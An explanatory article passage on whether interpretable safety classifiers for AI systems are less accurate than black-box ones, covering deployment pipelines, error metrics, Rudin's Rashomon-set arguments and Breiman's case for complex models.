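# Do interpretable safety classifiers for AI systems lose accuracy?

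## Safety classifiers and what makes one interpretable

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, a response or a whole exchange with an AI system as harmful or harmless. Companies run it alongside the AI system to block harmful requests, such as one for help with a weapon, and to withhold harmful answers. The best-known classifiers are neural networks with hundreds of millions or billions of parameters, and no one can follow how such a network decides on a label.

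Doctors and parole boards have for decades used simpler models that people can follow. People disagree about whether such models would make more mistakes as safety classifiers. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Others expect a real loss of accuracy on free text and would keep whichever model is more accurate. The answer depends a good deal on what one measures and which models one counts as interpretable.

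### One prompt on its way through

A product can screen the user's prompt before the main model sees it, the response before the user sees it, or both. According to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, blocking a bad prompt early avoids running the main model, while checking the response catches harmful answers to innocent-looking prompts. Other classifiers evaluate the prompt and response together. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a switch to this design, because an answer can look harmless without the question that prompted it.

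The classifier usually produces a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system flags the item. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free service of this kind. The service returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment or instructions for self-harm, plus one overall flag. The document does not give the thresholds.

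Large deployments chain several classifiers. OpenAI has described the chain around GPT-5.6, a family of three models from 2026. Suppose a user asks one of them for help with a respiratory-virus experiment that keeps failing. A fast classifier first checks only whether the conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. This one does, so it goes to a second model, a "safety reasoner", which places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk. In two of the three models, another set of classifiers monitors the main model's activations, the numbers the network computes to produce each word. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the response and runs a separate check, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

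The same question could come from a vaccine lab, and OpenAI lets vetted organizations apply for more permissive settings. Other users are still affected by the errors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about a later model, warns users that the checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

How much an error matters depends on which stage of the chain makes it. When a flag from the first classifier only sends the exchange to a better one, as in Anthropic's system, a false alarm uses some extra computation and the user never notices. The first stage can therefore raise many more false alarms than the stage that refuses.

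### Counting the errors

Take an invented day on which 10,000 prompts arrive, 100 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless (9,900) | 99 | 9,801 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the classifier wrongly flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful prompts that it misses, 20 of 100, or 20%. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that it catches, 80%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, 80 of 179, or 45%. Because harmful prompts are rare, more than half of the prompts that this classifier flags are harmless, even though its false positive rate is only 1%.

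F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.57 here. The share of correct labels is 98.8%, but a classifier that never flags anything would get 99%. For this reason, "accuracy" in arguments about safety classifiers is best read as general performance rather than this percentage.

Recall alone is not enough to judge a classifier, because one that flags everything has 100% recall. OpenAI reports 94.8% recall for the biology part of its GPT-5.6 system on a deliberately hard set of examples but gives no false positive rate alongside it, so readers cannot tell how often the system wrongly flags harmless users.

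All these figures are for a single threshold. Raising it lowers both the false positive rate and recall. The false positive rate at a threshold τ is the number of harmless items that score at or above τ, divided by the total number of harmless items. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes public code for text-similarity classifiers that got this rate wrong by interpolating between points on a curve instead of counting. For one classifier, the code gave a rate of 50%, when the actual count was 23 of 1,500, or 1.5%.

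AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold is lowered from the highest score to the lowest, and the area under it equals the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. If two harmful prompts score 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. With a threshold of 0.7, the classifier flags only one prompt, which is harmful. Adding 0.15 to every score leaves the ranking and AUROC unchanged, but one harmless prompt now scores above the threshold, so the false positive rate rises from zero to one in three.

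A classifier's false positive rate can rise sharply while its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a small classifier and its threshold fixed while replacing the underlying language model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. An operator who monitored only AUROC would have missed that the system was rejecting fifteen times as many harmless prompts.

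Average performance can also improve while performance at strict thresholds gets worse. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared language models that write out their reasoning before labeling a text with models that label it immediately. Reasoning tended to raise accuracy at the default threshold. But when they set the threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless items, one fine-tuned safety classifier caught 13.8% of harmful items with reasoning and 40.0% without. Reasoning had pushed scores toward the two extremes, so the classifier gave wrong answers with nearly as much confidence as right ones, and a strict threshold could not separate them. At the default threshold, the classifier with reasoning caught 76.9% of harmful items but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones.

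Another weakness of F1 is that it depends on the share of harmful items in the test set. The invented classifier above scores 0.57 when 1% of prompts are harmful, but 0.88 when half are, with the same recall and false positive rate. A useless classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 2π/(1+π), where π is the harmful share; *RUBRIC* (2026) gives a short proof. That classifier would score 0.13 on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts of which about 7% are toxic, and 0.62 on XSTest, where 200 of 450 hand-written prompts are unsafe. Artificial Analysis averages F1 over these two sets and a third for its headline figure, but sensibly also publishes recall and specificity (the share of harmless items let through) separately.

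### Interpretable, or merely explained

Rudin distinguishes two meanings of "black box". A model may be too complicated for any human to understand, or it may be proprietary. Her example of a model that is proprietary but not too complicated is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if its owner disclosed it.

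Safety classifiers can be hard to interpret because they are secret, because they are too complex to follow, or both. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 safety classifiers and found that several commercial services return a verdict without any score. Anyone can download the code and weights of the classifier in *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), but it has 300 million parameters, too many for a reader to trace how it reaches a verdict.

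Rudin defines an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain, such as that a risk should never fall as a certain quantity rises. She offers no all-purpose test for interpretability and allows for a spectrum, from models in which a person can see how all the variables work together to models with only a light constraint. The stricter end of that spectrum is the relevant one for a safety classifier, whose form has to be restricted enough for a person to follow how it reaches each decision.

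Attaching an explanation to a black box is different from using an interpretable classifier. Suppose a neural network flags the virus question. A second program deletes the words of the prompt one at a time, records how far the score drops, and highlights "virus" and "experiment". The result is a post-hoc explanation, meaning an account of the decision that a separate method produces after training. The network is as complicated as before, and now both it and the explanation need checking. The explanation's fidelity, which is how closely it matches what the network computes, may be high or low. Fidelity is hardly a concern with a short list of rules, because the computer applies the same rules that a person reads.

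Writers on language models often use "interpretable" more loosely, so two people can agree that a classifier is interpretable and mean quite different things. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretation as extracting knowledge from a model to explain its behavior in terms humans understand. That definition includes the word-deleting program. The survey also leaves out methods that need major changes to a model's architecture, which roughly excludes Rudin's kind of model.

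### Five designs, and what a person can read in each

Rule lists and scorecards are the most transparent classifiers. A rule list is a short chain of if-then statements, and the first one that fits decides the case. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin describes, searches for the list that minimizes the share of training cases it gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to be included. A scorecard adds up small whole numbers. In one that predicts rearrest within three years, two or more prior arrests add one point and being 40 or older at release subtracts one; a total of 1 means a risk of 50%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%. A person can read either kind of model and work out its result by hand. Both are harder to apply to text, because a prompt doesn't come labeled "asks for dangerous instructions" the way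 a court file comes with a number of prior arrests. That label has to be produced first, and if a neural network produces it, that part of the classifier is still opaque.

An additive model gives each input its own curve and sums the results: score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where b is a constant. One can plot each curve and see what each input contributed to a given decision. The curves can bend, which makes the model more flexible than a scorecard. A model with ten curves is easy to understand as a whole, but one with a curve for every word in the language is not, even though each curve is still easy to read. The concern about where the inputs come from also applies to additive models.

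In a concept bottleneck, the decision must pass through a layer of named, human-readable concepts. A network might estimate whether a prompt names a dangerous agent, whether it asks for instructions and whether it has a plausible educational purpose, and a small formula would then turn these estimates into a verdict. A person can read the estimates and the formula, but can't see how the network arrived at each estimate. Zaratiana and colleagues' classifier comes close to this design. It scores 14 categories of harm, and a fixed rule marks the prompt unsafe if any category other than "benign" comes up. But the same network also produces a direct safe-or-unsafe label, which can mark a prompt unsafe on its own, so the decision doesn't always depend on the categories.

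Probes are small classifiers that engineers train on the internal activations of a larger model. Most are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. They rely on the idea, which Lee and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept such as harmfulness corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Probes add very little computation, since the main model has already computed the activations. Anthropic uses one as its first-stage screen, and Google has added probes to production deployments of Gemini, according to the acknowledgements of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Linear probes are interpretable only in a limited sense. Anyone can check the arithmetic, because it is a single weighted sum, but the thousands of weights apply to unnamed quantities produced by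 a model that nobody can follow, so people can't tell what the sum represents.

The last design is a language model that writes out its reasons. An operator gives it a policy in ordinary words, and it produces reasoning and a label. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* presents one such model, and the safety reasoner behind GPT-5.6 is similar. This design is the easiest of the five to read but in one respect the hardest to trust, because the text is the output of a black box whose form is unconstrained. In the experiments by Chegini and colleagues, the number compared with the threshold was the probability the network gave to the label after it finished reasoning, not anything in the written reasons. A reader can see an argument for the label but has to find out by other means whether that argument produced it.

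### What a fair test would need

The accuracy loss from interpretability is the drop in performance when an interpretable model replaces the best black box on the same task, with the same data and tuning effort. Suppose both models flag 1% of harmless prompts, and the black box catches 80% of harmful ones while the interpretable model catches 76%. The loss is then four percentage points of recall at a 1% false positive rate, and it may be quite different at other rates.

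A fair comparison between an interpretable classifier and another model requires training both on the same examples and giving them the same test. The choice of test can outweigh other differences. Kang and colleagues measured an F1 of 83.5 out of 100 for Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, on cybersecurity and 5.3 on material based on the EU's AI Act. Training data matter as much. OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat gpt-oss-safeguard working from a written policy. That is useful to a buyer, but it does not isolate the effect of having a model write out its reasons, because the two systems also learned from different material.

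Designs that use a language model should also share the same underlying one. If a concept bottleneck is built on a small network and the black box on one fifty times larger, the accuracy gap may be due to size. *Reasoning's Razor* is a decent example to follow because it uses one base model and one training set, and compares results with written reasoning on and off. League tables compare finished products. Artificial Analysis gave every classifier the same 7,232 prompts, which is fair to the products, but they differ in size, maker and training, so gaps in their scores can't be attributed to design alone.

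Equal tuning effort is harder to verify. Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare CART, a decision-tree method from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and blame interpretability for the result. Unequal effort can also hide a real loss of accuracy, if researchers spend months on features for the interpretable model but run the black box on its default settings.

The last step is to choose each model's threshold. Both models need the same selection rule, but the resulting thresholds may differ because a score of 0.5 can mean different things in different models. *Gate AI* (2026) uses a reasonable rule. It selects the threshold with the best F1 among those that keep false positives at or below 1%, using predictions for items outside the training folds, and applies that threshold unchanged to every dataset. Maximizing F1 without such a limit is riskier. *RUBRIC* shows that when a validation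 set contains few harmful items, changing a single label can move the "best" threshold to one end of the scale, where the classifier flags everything or almost nothing. A small test set also makes the final comparison less reliable. With 100 harmful prompts, a four-point gap in recall is a difference of four prompts, which could easily be due to chance.

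## The case that interpretable models need not be less accurate

Rudin thinks people often assume the result of such a comparison without running it. Her first example is a chart that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, printed in a 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI. It places families of algorithms along a curve, with accuracy falling as explainability rises. DARPA did not base the chart on data. The axes have no scale, and it is unclear which algorithms, on which dataset, would produce such a smooth curve.

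Charts based on real measurements can also mislead, for example by using CART, a method from 1984, to represent all decision trees. CART builds a tree from the top, picks the split that looks best at each point and never revisits it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report that it rarely finds any of the near-best small trees for a dataset, even after many reruns on different subsamples. CART's accuracy therefore reflects an old search method as much as it reflects decision trees. A chart can also mislead by showing the effect of removing parts of a complex model. Accuracy will drop, but as Rudin points out, nobody would analyze a real problem that way.

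Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but she claims only that it is not inevitable, especially for structured data whose inputs are meaningful by themselves. She concedes that some applications may need a complete black box, though she had not yet met one in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and credit. Rudin and Carlson (2019) similarly write in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that most methods perform about equally well on inputs like age or blood pressure after proper tuning. They suggest trying a neural network for raw pixels or sound, or wherever algorithms differ widely in performance.

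Rudin thinks some interpretability is possible even for images. She describes image classifiers with an added "prototype layer", which compares parts of a new photo with parts of training photos, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The network then identifies the species from a weighted sum of these similarities. So far these networks have been about as accurate as the black-box networks they were built from. However, a neural network still computes the similarities, so a person can see which parts matched but not exactly why.

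### The New York power grid

Much of Rudin's confidence comes from a project she joined in 2007 to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes. *A Process for Predicting Manhole Events in Manhattan* (Rudin, 2010) describes the product as a ranking of manholes by vulnerability, which helped to decide what to repair first. According to Rudin (2012), the city had over 94,000 miles of high-voltage underground cable, and at least 5% of Manhattan's low-voltage cables dated from before 1930. The records were hard to join together. They included trouble tickets that dispatchers had typed as free text, cable accounts going back to the 1890s and the results of a new inspection program.

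In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin recalls that the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. Complex methods such as boosting, which adds up many small models, did no better than logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. But the power engineers could discuss the logistic regression models with her team, and their comments helped the team find problems in the dataset and refine the question. The team then corrected the data and trained again. Rudin reports that these rounds of correction improved the results significantly and were far more valuable than any choice of algorithm. The most accurate predictors at the end were models with few, meaningful inputs. She concludes that the trade-off can run in reverse, with more interpretability leading to more accuracy.

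This is one team's account of its own work, and Rudin gives no figure for how much the corrections helped. Clean data also helps every algorithm, so another team could use a readable model to find the errors and then train a black box on the corrected records. The 1% figure suggests that team would have gained little in New York, but its approach might be the best one on a problem where the algorithms differ more.

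### Many good models for one dataset

To explain why such different algorithms perform equally well, Rudin starts from an observation made in 2001 by the statistician Leo Breiman, one of CART's inventors. Breiman noted that many different models often have about the same error on a given dataset. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Akira Kurosawa film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

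Breiman nevertheless believed that accuracy generally requires complexity. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, disagreed in a published comment. He had found that models with 27 to 36 inputs all performed the same on test data, and that a scorecard slightly beat a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

Credit scoring supplied a better-documented case in 2018. Fair Isaac, by then known as FICO, released loan data with 23 inputs and asked contestants to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted a readable additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues compare it with six other methods:

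| Model | Test accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Support vector machine (straight boundary) | 72.0% | 0.795 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

Accuracy varied by two or three points between test folds, so most of these gaps are too small to mean much. The models also rely on different inputs to reach similar scores. Scrambling the input that measures how heavily applicants use their revolving credit raises logistic regression's loss by 23% but leaves the additive model's unchanged. The result in the top row is slightly less trustworthy because the additive model's designers ran the comparison. They had no such stake in plain logistic regression, which did nearly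 as well.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn Breiman's observation into a definition. Let F be a class of models, let L̂(f) be the average loss of model f on the training data, and let f̂ be the model in F with the lowest loss. For a chosen margin θ, the Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

Suppose a model's loss is the share of 1,000 training cases that it gets wrong, and the best model in F makes 300 errors, for a loss of 0.300. With θ at 0.02, the set contains every model in F with a loss of at most 0.320, or 320 errors. A list of three rules that makes 312 errors is in the set, but one that makes 330 is not. If the best model is a black box, replacing it with the 312-error list lowers accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on these data.

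For Rudin's purpose, F has to include black boxes as well as interpretable models. If F contained only short rule lists, its best member could be far less accurate than a neural network, and membership in the set would show nothing about how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model.

If only 1% of prompts are harmful and θ is 0.02, even a classifier that never flags anything would belong to the Rashomon set. A developer of safety classifiers would therefore need a loss that penalizes missed harmful prompts more heavily.

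Two models in the set can also classify the same case differently, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. The black box with 300 errors and the rule list with 312 must differ on at least 12 cases, and they differ on 612 if they have no errors in common.

The Rashomon ratio is the size of the Rashomon set divided by the size of F, measured by volume instead of by count when F is infinite. Suppose 1% of the models in a class of 100,000 are good, and we pick 500 models at random to represent the simple ones. The chance that none of the 500 is good is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. Semenova and colleagues prove a result of this kind, but acknowledge that simple models are not really a random sample.

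Measured ratios are far below 1%. Even the "large" ratios in the experiments were around 10⁻³⁷ percent for decision trees of depth seven. That fraction can still contain a vast number of trees, since there are about 3 × 10³⁸ ways just to label the 128 leaves of one tree, but a random draw of 500 would almost certainly miss them all. A convincing argument has to use what is known about how simple models relate to complex ones.

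### The packing argument

Think of each model as a point in space, where the distance between two models reflects how much their outputs differ. A ball of radius δ contains every model within distance δ of its center. Let F₂ be a complex class and F₁ a simpler class inside it. Semenova and colleagues need two assumptions:

1. For every model f₂ in the Rashomon set of F₂, there is a model f₁ in F₁ with ‖f₂ − f₁‖ ≤ δ.
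2. The Rashomon set is large enough to contain balls of radius δ. Their theorem ties this to a smoothness condition on the loss ℓ, which must be bounded and satisfy |ℓ(f, z) − ℓ(g, z)| ≤ K‖f − g‖ for all models f and g, every data point z and some fixed number K.

Suppose we fit as many non-overlapping balls as possible into the Rashomon set. The center of each ball is an accurate complex model, so by the first assumption the ball also contains a simple one. The simple model is accurate too, because the whole ball lies inside the set. Since the balls do not overlap, each contains a different simple model. There are therefore at least as many simple, accurate models as balls, and a larger Rashomon set has room for more balls.

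Under the smoothness condition, two models a distance δ apart differ in loss by at most Kδ, so accuracy cannot fall sharply between nearby models. If the best loss is 0.30, K is 1 and δ is 0.01, then a simple model within δ of the best one has a loss of at most 0.31. With θ at 0.02, that model is inside the set. The theorem also bounds the gap between these simple models' training loss and their loss on new data, and this bound depends on the complexity of F₁ rather than that of F₂.

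The argument depends mostly on the first assumption. If every good black box has a simple model close to it, it follows easily that some simple models are accurate. The assumption is useful only if δ is small for the particular class of models and the particular problem. There is some reason to expect this for trees, since Rudin and colleagues point out that small trees approximate deeper ones well and that any set of boosted trees is equivalent to one deeper tree. The distance between a five-rule list and a large language model could be considerable.

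Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of these conditions are hard to verify in practice. The smoothness condition also excludes some obvious choices of loss. Counting errors, as in the three-rule example, generally violates it because a tiny change in a model's score can flip a label.

### One curve in 52 datasets

Semenova and colleagues studied real data using 52 datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection that researchers use for benchmarks. For the 38 datasets where the task was to predict a category, they used full decision trees of depth one to seven. At each depth they recorded the lowest training error and estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 trees for each split of the data, with θ set to 0.05. For the other 14, where the task was to predict a number, they used polynomials of degree one to eight.

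They then plotted training error on the horizontal axis against the logarithm of the ratio on the vertical axis (for the polynomials, the volume of the set). As trees get deeper, the error first falls while the ratio stays level or rises, and then the error barely changes while the ratio drops sharply. They call the resulting Γ-shaped plot the Rashomon curve. It appeared in all 52 datasets, though some showed only part of it. On the easiest datasets, a single split was already accurate enough that only the vertical part remained.

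The corner of the curve, or "elbow", marks the simplest class that gets close to the lowest training error. This class also tended to do at least as well on new data as the deeper classes.

This fits Rudin's claim, but the support is weaker than it might seem from "52 out of 52". Each class of trees includes the shallower ones, so its best training error cannot be higher than theirs, which guarantees part of the pattern. The curve also compares small trees with bigger trees, not with the best black box.

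Semenova and colleagues came closer to that comparison in another experiment, running logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on the 38 classification datasets. Wherever the Rashomon ratio was large, the five methods were within about five percentage points of one another in accuracy. Where it was small, they differed widely on some datasets but not on others. A large ratio is therefore a good sign for simple models, but a small one is weak evidence either way. However, five points is a generous definition of similar accuracy, and most of the datasets had only 15 to 25 input variables.

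The experiment suggests that an analyst can easily test whether a simple model is worth searching for by running several standard algorithms. If very different ones reach similar accuracy, the search is probably worth the effort.

### From noise to simpler models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the large Rashomon sets of many datasets to label noise, which is randomness or error in the labels. With such noise, identical cases can have different labels. For example, two people with the same record may leave prison on the same day, and only one of them may commit another crime. The researchers argue in four steps that this noise leads to simpler models.

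First, noise makes a model's losses more variable. If each case scores 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, a model that is wrong on 10% of cases has a loss variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Flipping 20% of the labels at random raises the error rate to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% and the variance to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19.

Second, greater variance makes the training data a poorer guide to new cases. Let L(f) be the expected loss on new cases, n the number of training cases, R the set of models whose expected loss is near the best, |R| their number and σ² the largest variance among them. With probability at least 1 − α, every model in R satisfies

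L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ (2/3n) log(|R|/α) + √((2σ²/n) log(|R|/α))

If σ² rises from 0.09 to 0.19, the second term grows by nearly half.

Third, the analyst finds through cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on held-out parts of the data, that a complex model has fitted the noise. A sensible analyst then switches to a simpler class of models. Semenova and colleagues simulated this on four real datasets by adding noise and using cross-validation to choose the depth of CART decision trees. The chosen trees became shallower as they added more noise.

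Fourth, good models make up a larger share of the simpler class, because the number of bad trees grows faster than the number of good ones as trees get deeper. The 2023 paper proves this for full decision trees, assuming that every leaf of a good tree is right clearly more often than wrong and that the data contain enough unhelpful inputs. Measurements on 19 datasets show the same pattern. When the share of good models is large, the packing argument may then lead to even simpler models.

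Noise is also linked more directly to the size of the set. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and counted the small trees whose error stayed close to the best. On average, the count rose as noise increased.

Some of the four steps are less certain than others. The second relies on an upper limit, which can rise without the actual gap rising, and the third is about how analysts behave. Semenova and colleagues write that experiments support the connection between noise and large Rashomon sets more than tight mathematical bounds do. If nothing else changed, a hundred times as many training cases would cut the second term of the bound by a factor of ten, so a company with millions of labeled prompts has less reason to simplify.

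A problem without noise can also have a large Rashomon set. Rudin and colleagues mention a standard collection of handwritten digits, where the labels are clean but the classes are so far apart that almost any method works. They also say that if a complicated rule generates the labels without any noise, the set can be tiny, and a simple model will probably lose accuracy. Rudin therefore limits the argument to noisy problems, so whether it applies to harmful text remains an open question.

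### Finding the model

Even with a proof that a good simple model exists, finding it can be hard because there are so many candidates. A scorecard that gives each of 20 inputs a whole number of points from −10 to 10 has 21²⁰ possible versions, or about 3 × 10²⁶. Finding the best scorecard or the best small decision tree is computationally hard in the worst case.

The theorems also use "simple" in a technical sense, to mean that a class contains fewer models or scores lower on a mathematical measure of complexity. A polynomial of degree three in 20 variables is much simpler than one of degree five because it has at most 1,771 terms instead of 53,130, but no reader could follow either. Interpretability also depends on the reader, since a model that makes sense to an engineer may be opaque to a content moderator. To apply the theorems to interpretable models, someone has to choose a class whose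 members a particular reader can understand, and the first assumption has to hold for that class. The assumption is less likely to hold as the class becomes more restricted.

Researchers have improved the search with algorithms that optimize the whole tree at once, whereas CART chooses one split at a time. Like CORELS, the rule-list algorithm from the previous section, these algorithms minimize error plus a penalty, but the penalty is for each leaf instead of each rule. Optimizing the whole tree helps when inputs are informative only in combination. Suppose a label is positive when exactly one of two conditions holds, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither condition predicts the label by itself, so splitting on either one doesn't improve CART's score. A search over whole trees can find the four-leaf tree that classifies every case correctly.

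CORELS can prove that its rule list is the best without checking every list. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 312 of 1,000 cases. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, its total is 0.342. If the first four rules of another list already misclassify 310 cases, that list will total at least 0.350 whatever rules follow, so CORELS can discard every list that begins with those four rules. With such shortcuts and specialized data structures, CORELS found the best list for a Florida criminal-justice dataset in under a minute.

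The GOSDT algorithm does the same job for trees. In 8.1 seconds it found a seven-leaf tree for the FICO data that is about 72% accurate, level with the neural network and the boosted trees in the table. A later version saves time by considering only the splits used by boosted trees, a black-box model. A third program, FastSparse, took 3.15 seconds to build an additive model with 11 inputs and an accuracy of 72.3%.

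The points in a scorecard must be whole numbers. The quick way to get them is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights, but this tends to hurt accuracy. RiskSLIM searches over whole-number points directly. It minimizes the logistic loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct label a low probability, plus a penalty for each input that receives points. It approximates the curved loss with flat surfaces, solves that easier problem and adds surfaces to improve the approximation. When the solution contains fractions, it splits the problem into smaller ones. According to Rudin, one of her collaborators had spent months trying to build a scorecard by hand. With a moderate number of inputs, she says, RiskSLIM finds the best scorecard or one close to it in a few minutes, however many cases there are.

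Some newer programs return many good models instead of one. TreeFARMS lists every small tree in the Rashomon set, so people can browse the trees and pick one that they understand and that fits their knowledge of the field. This partly solves the problem that readers differ in what they find simple.

Exact search also helps explain why a small tree performs poorly. When CART produces a poor tree, the cause could be the search or the limit on size. If an algorithm proves that no seven-leaf tree does better on the training data than the one it found, and the black box still leads by five points on new cases, then trees of that size do lose accuracy with those inputs. Better inputs might remove the loss, but these algorithms do not create inputs, so a classifier for prompts would need another method to supply them.

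Rudin wants policymakers to make companies look for an interpretable model first. Her stronger proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. The weaker one would require any organization that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

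## The case that black-box models are more accurate and should be used

Rudin builds on Breiman's observation that many different models can have about the same error, but Breiman recommended black boxes. He wrote in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler is better. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterward.

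### Trees and forests

Breiman's main evidence was a comparison of single CART trees with random forests. A random forest consists of perhaps 100 trees, each grown with some randomness, and the label with the most votes wins. Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. Forests got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because nobody can trace the votes of 100 trees. The forest made fewer test errors on all ten of his datasets, including these five:

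| Dataset | Error of single tree | Error of forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Rudin answered in 2025 that Breiman seems to have meant only plain linear models and CART trees by "simple". A linear model must change the predicted risk of rearrest by the same amount for every year of age. The actual risk falls with age and then levels off, and an additive model can follow that shape. CART's performance also doesn't show the best a decision tree can do, though Rudin grants that the computers Breiman had could not have searched for a better one.

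The table fits Rudin's distinction between noisy and clean problems fairly well. The forest leads by one point on the noisy diabetes data and by nine to eleven points on letters and digits, which usually have one right answer. Rudin counts language processing among the clean problems and accepts that very large neural networks dominate it. If recognizing harmful text is like recognizing letters, Breiman's advice is probably right for safety classifiers.

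Breiman also thought that a black box could teach people more than a readable model, and for him the goal was "not interpretability, but accurate information." In data on 155 hepatitis patients with 19 variables, logistic regression predicted survival wrongly for 17.4%. Variables 7 and 11 looked most important from its coefficients, but a regression on those two alone was wrong for 22.9%. A random forest was wrong for 12.3% and ranked variables 12 and 17 as most important, either of which gave an error of 14.3% by itself. Someone who read the regression would have been misled about which measurements matter.

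The example also supports Rudin's argument. A forest with a single input is a curve that anyone can plot and read. This one came within two percentage points of the full forest's accuracy, a difference of about three patients, and did better than the regression that used all 19 variables.

Breiman had little patience with clients who wanted to see how a model worked. He described a computer scientist who managed stock portfolios with neural networks. The computer scientist fitted simple decision trees to the networks' outputs and showed clients the trees. "Keeps them happy!" he said. The trees were post-hoc explanations, so the clients saw a different model from the one used to invest their money.

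### The best model in a smaller class

Better algorithms could overturn any comparison of trees with forests. A more general argument needs only the fact that interpretable models are part of a larger class. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid having to define interpretability. They assume that someone can judge each model in a class F₂ to be interpretable or not, and let F₁ contain the models that pass. If L(f) is the expected loss on new cases, here the chance of a wrong label, then

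min L(f) over F₂ ≤ min L(f) over F₁

The best model in F₁ also belongs to F₂, so the best model in F₂ is at least as good. Suppose the best model in F₂ mislabels 10% of new prompts and the best interpretable one 15%. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) calls this five-point difference the "price" of interpretability. If the 10% model were interpretable, the difference would be zero. Rudin can therefore accept the inequality, since it rules out only a negative difference.

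Even that holds only for the best model in each class, and nobody can identify it from a finite dataset. Developers instead pick the model f̂ that does best on their training data. If L* is the lowest expected loss in the class, then

L(f̂) = L* + (L(f̂) − L*)

The first term, L*, is the approximation error, which more data does not reduce. The second is the estimation error, which arises because the training data do not perfectly represent new cases. Enlarging the class never raises the approximation error, but it often raises the estimation error because more models fit the training data by chance.

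Dziugaite and colleagues use a standard upper bound on the estimation error that is roughly proportional to √(d/n). Here n is the number of training examples, so four times as many examples cut the bound in half. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of cases that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Classifiers that flag every score above some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. They can't label two prompts in every possible way because, if the prompts score 0.3 and 0.8, no threshold flags only the first.

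### When limited data reverses the ranking

In the following invented example, the estimation error shrinks at exactly that rate. Each cell adds the approximation error and the estimation error.

| Training examples | Black box | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% + 20% = 30% | 15% + 5% = 20% |
| 9,000 | 10% + 6.7% = 16.7% | 15% + 1.7% = 16.7% |
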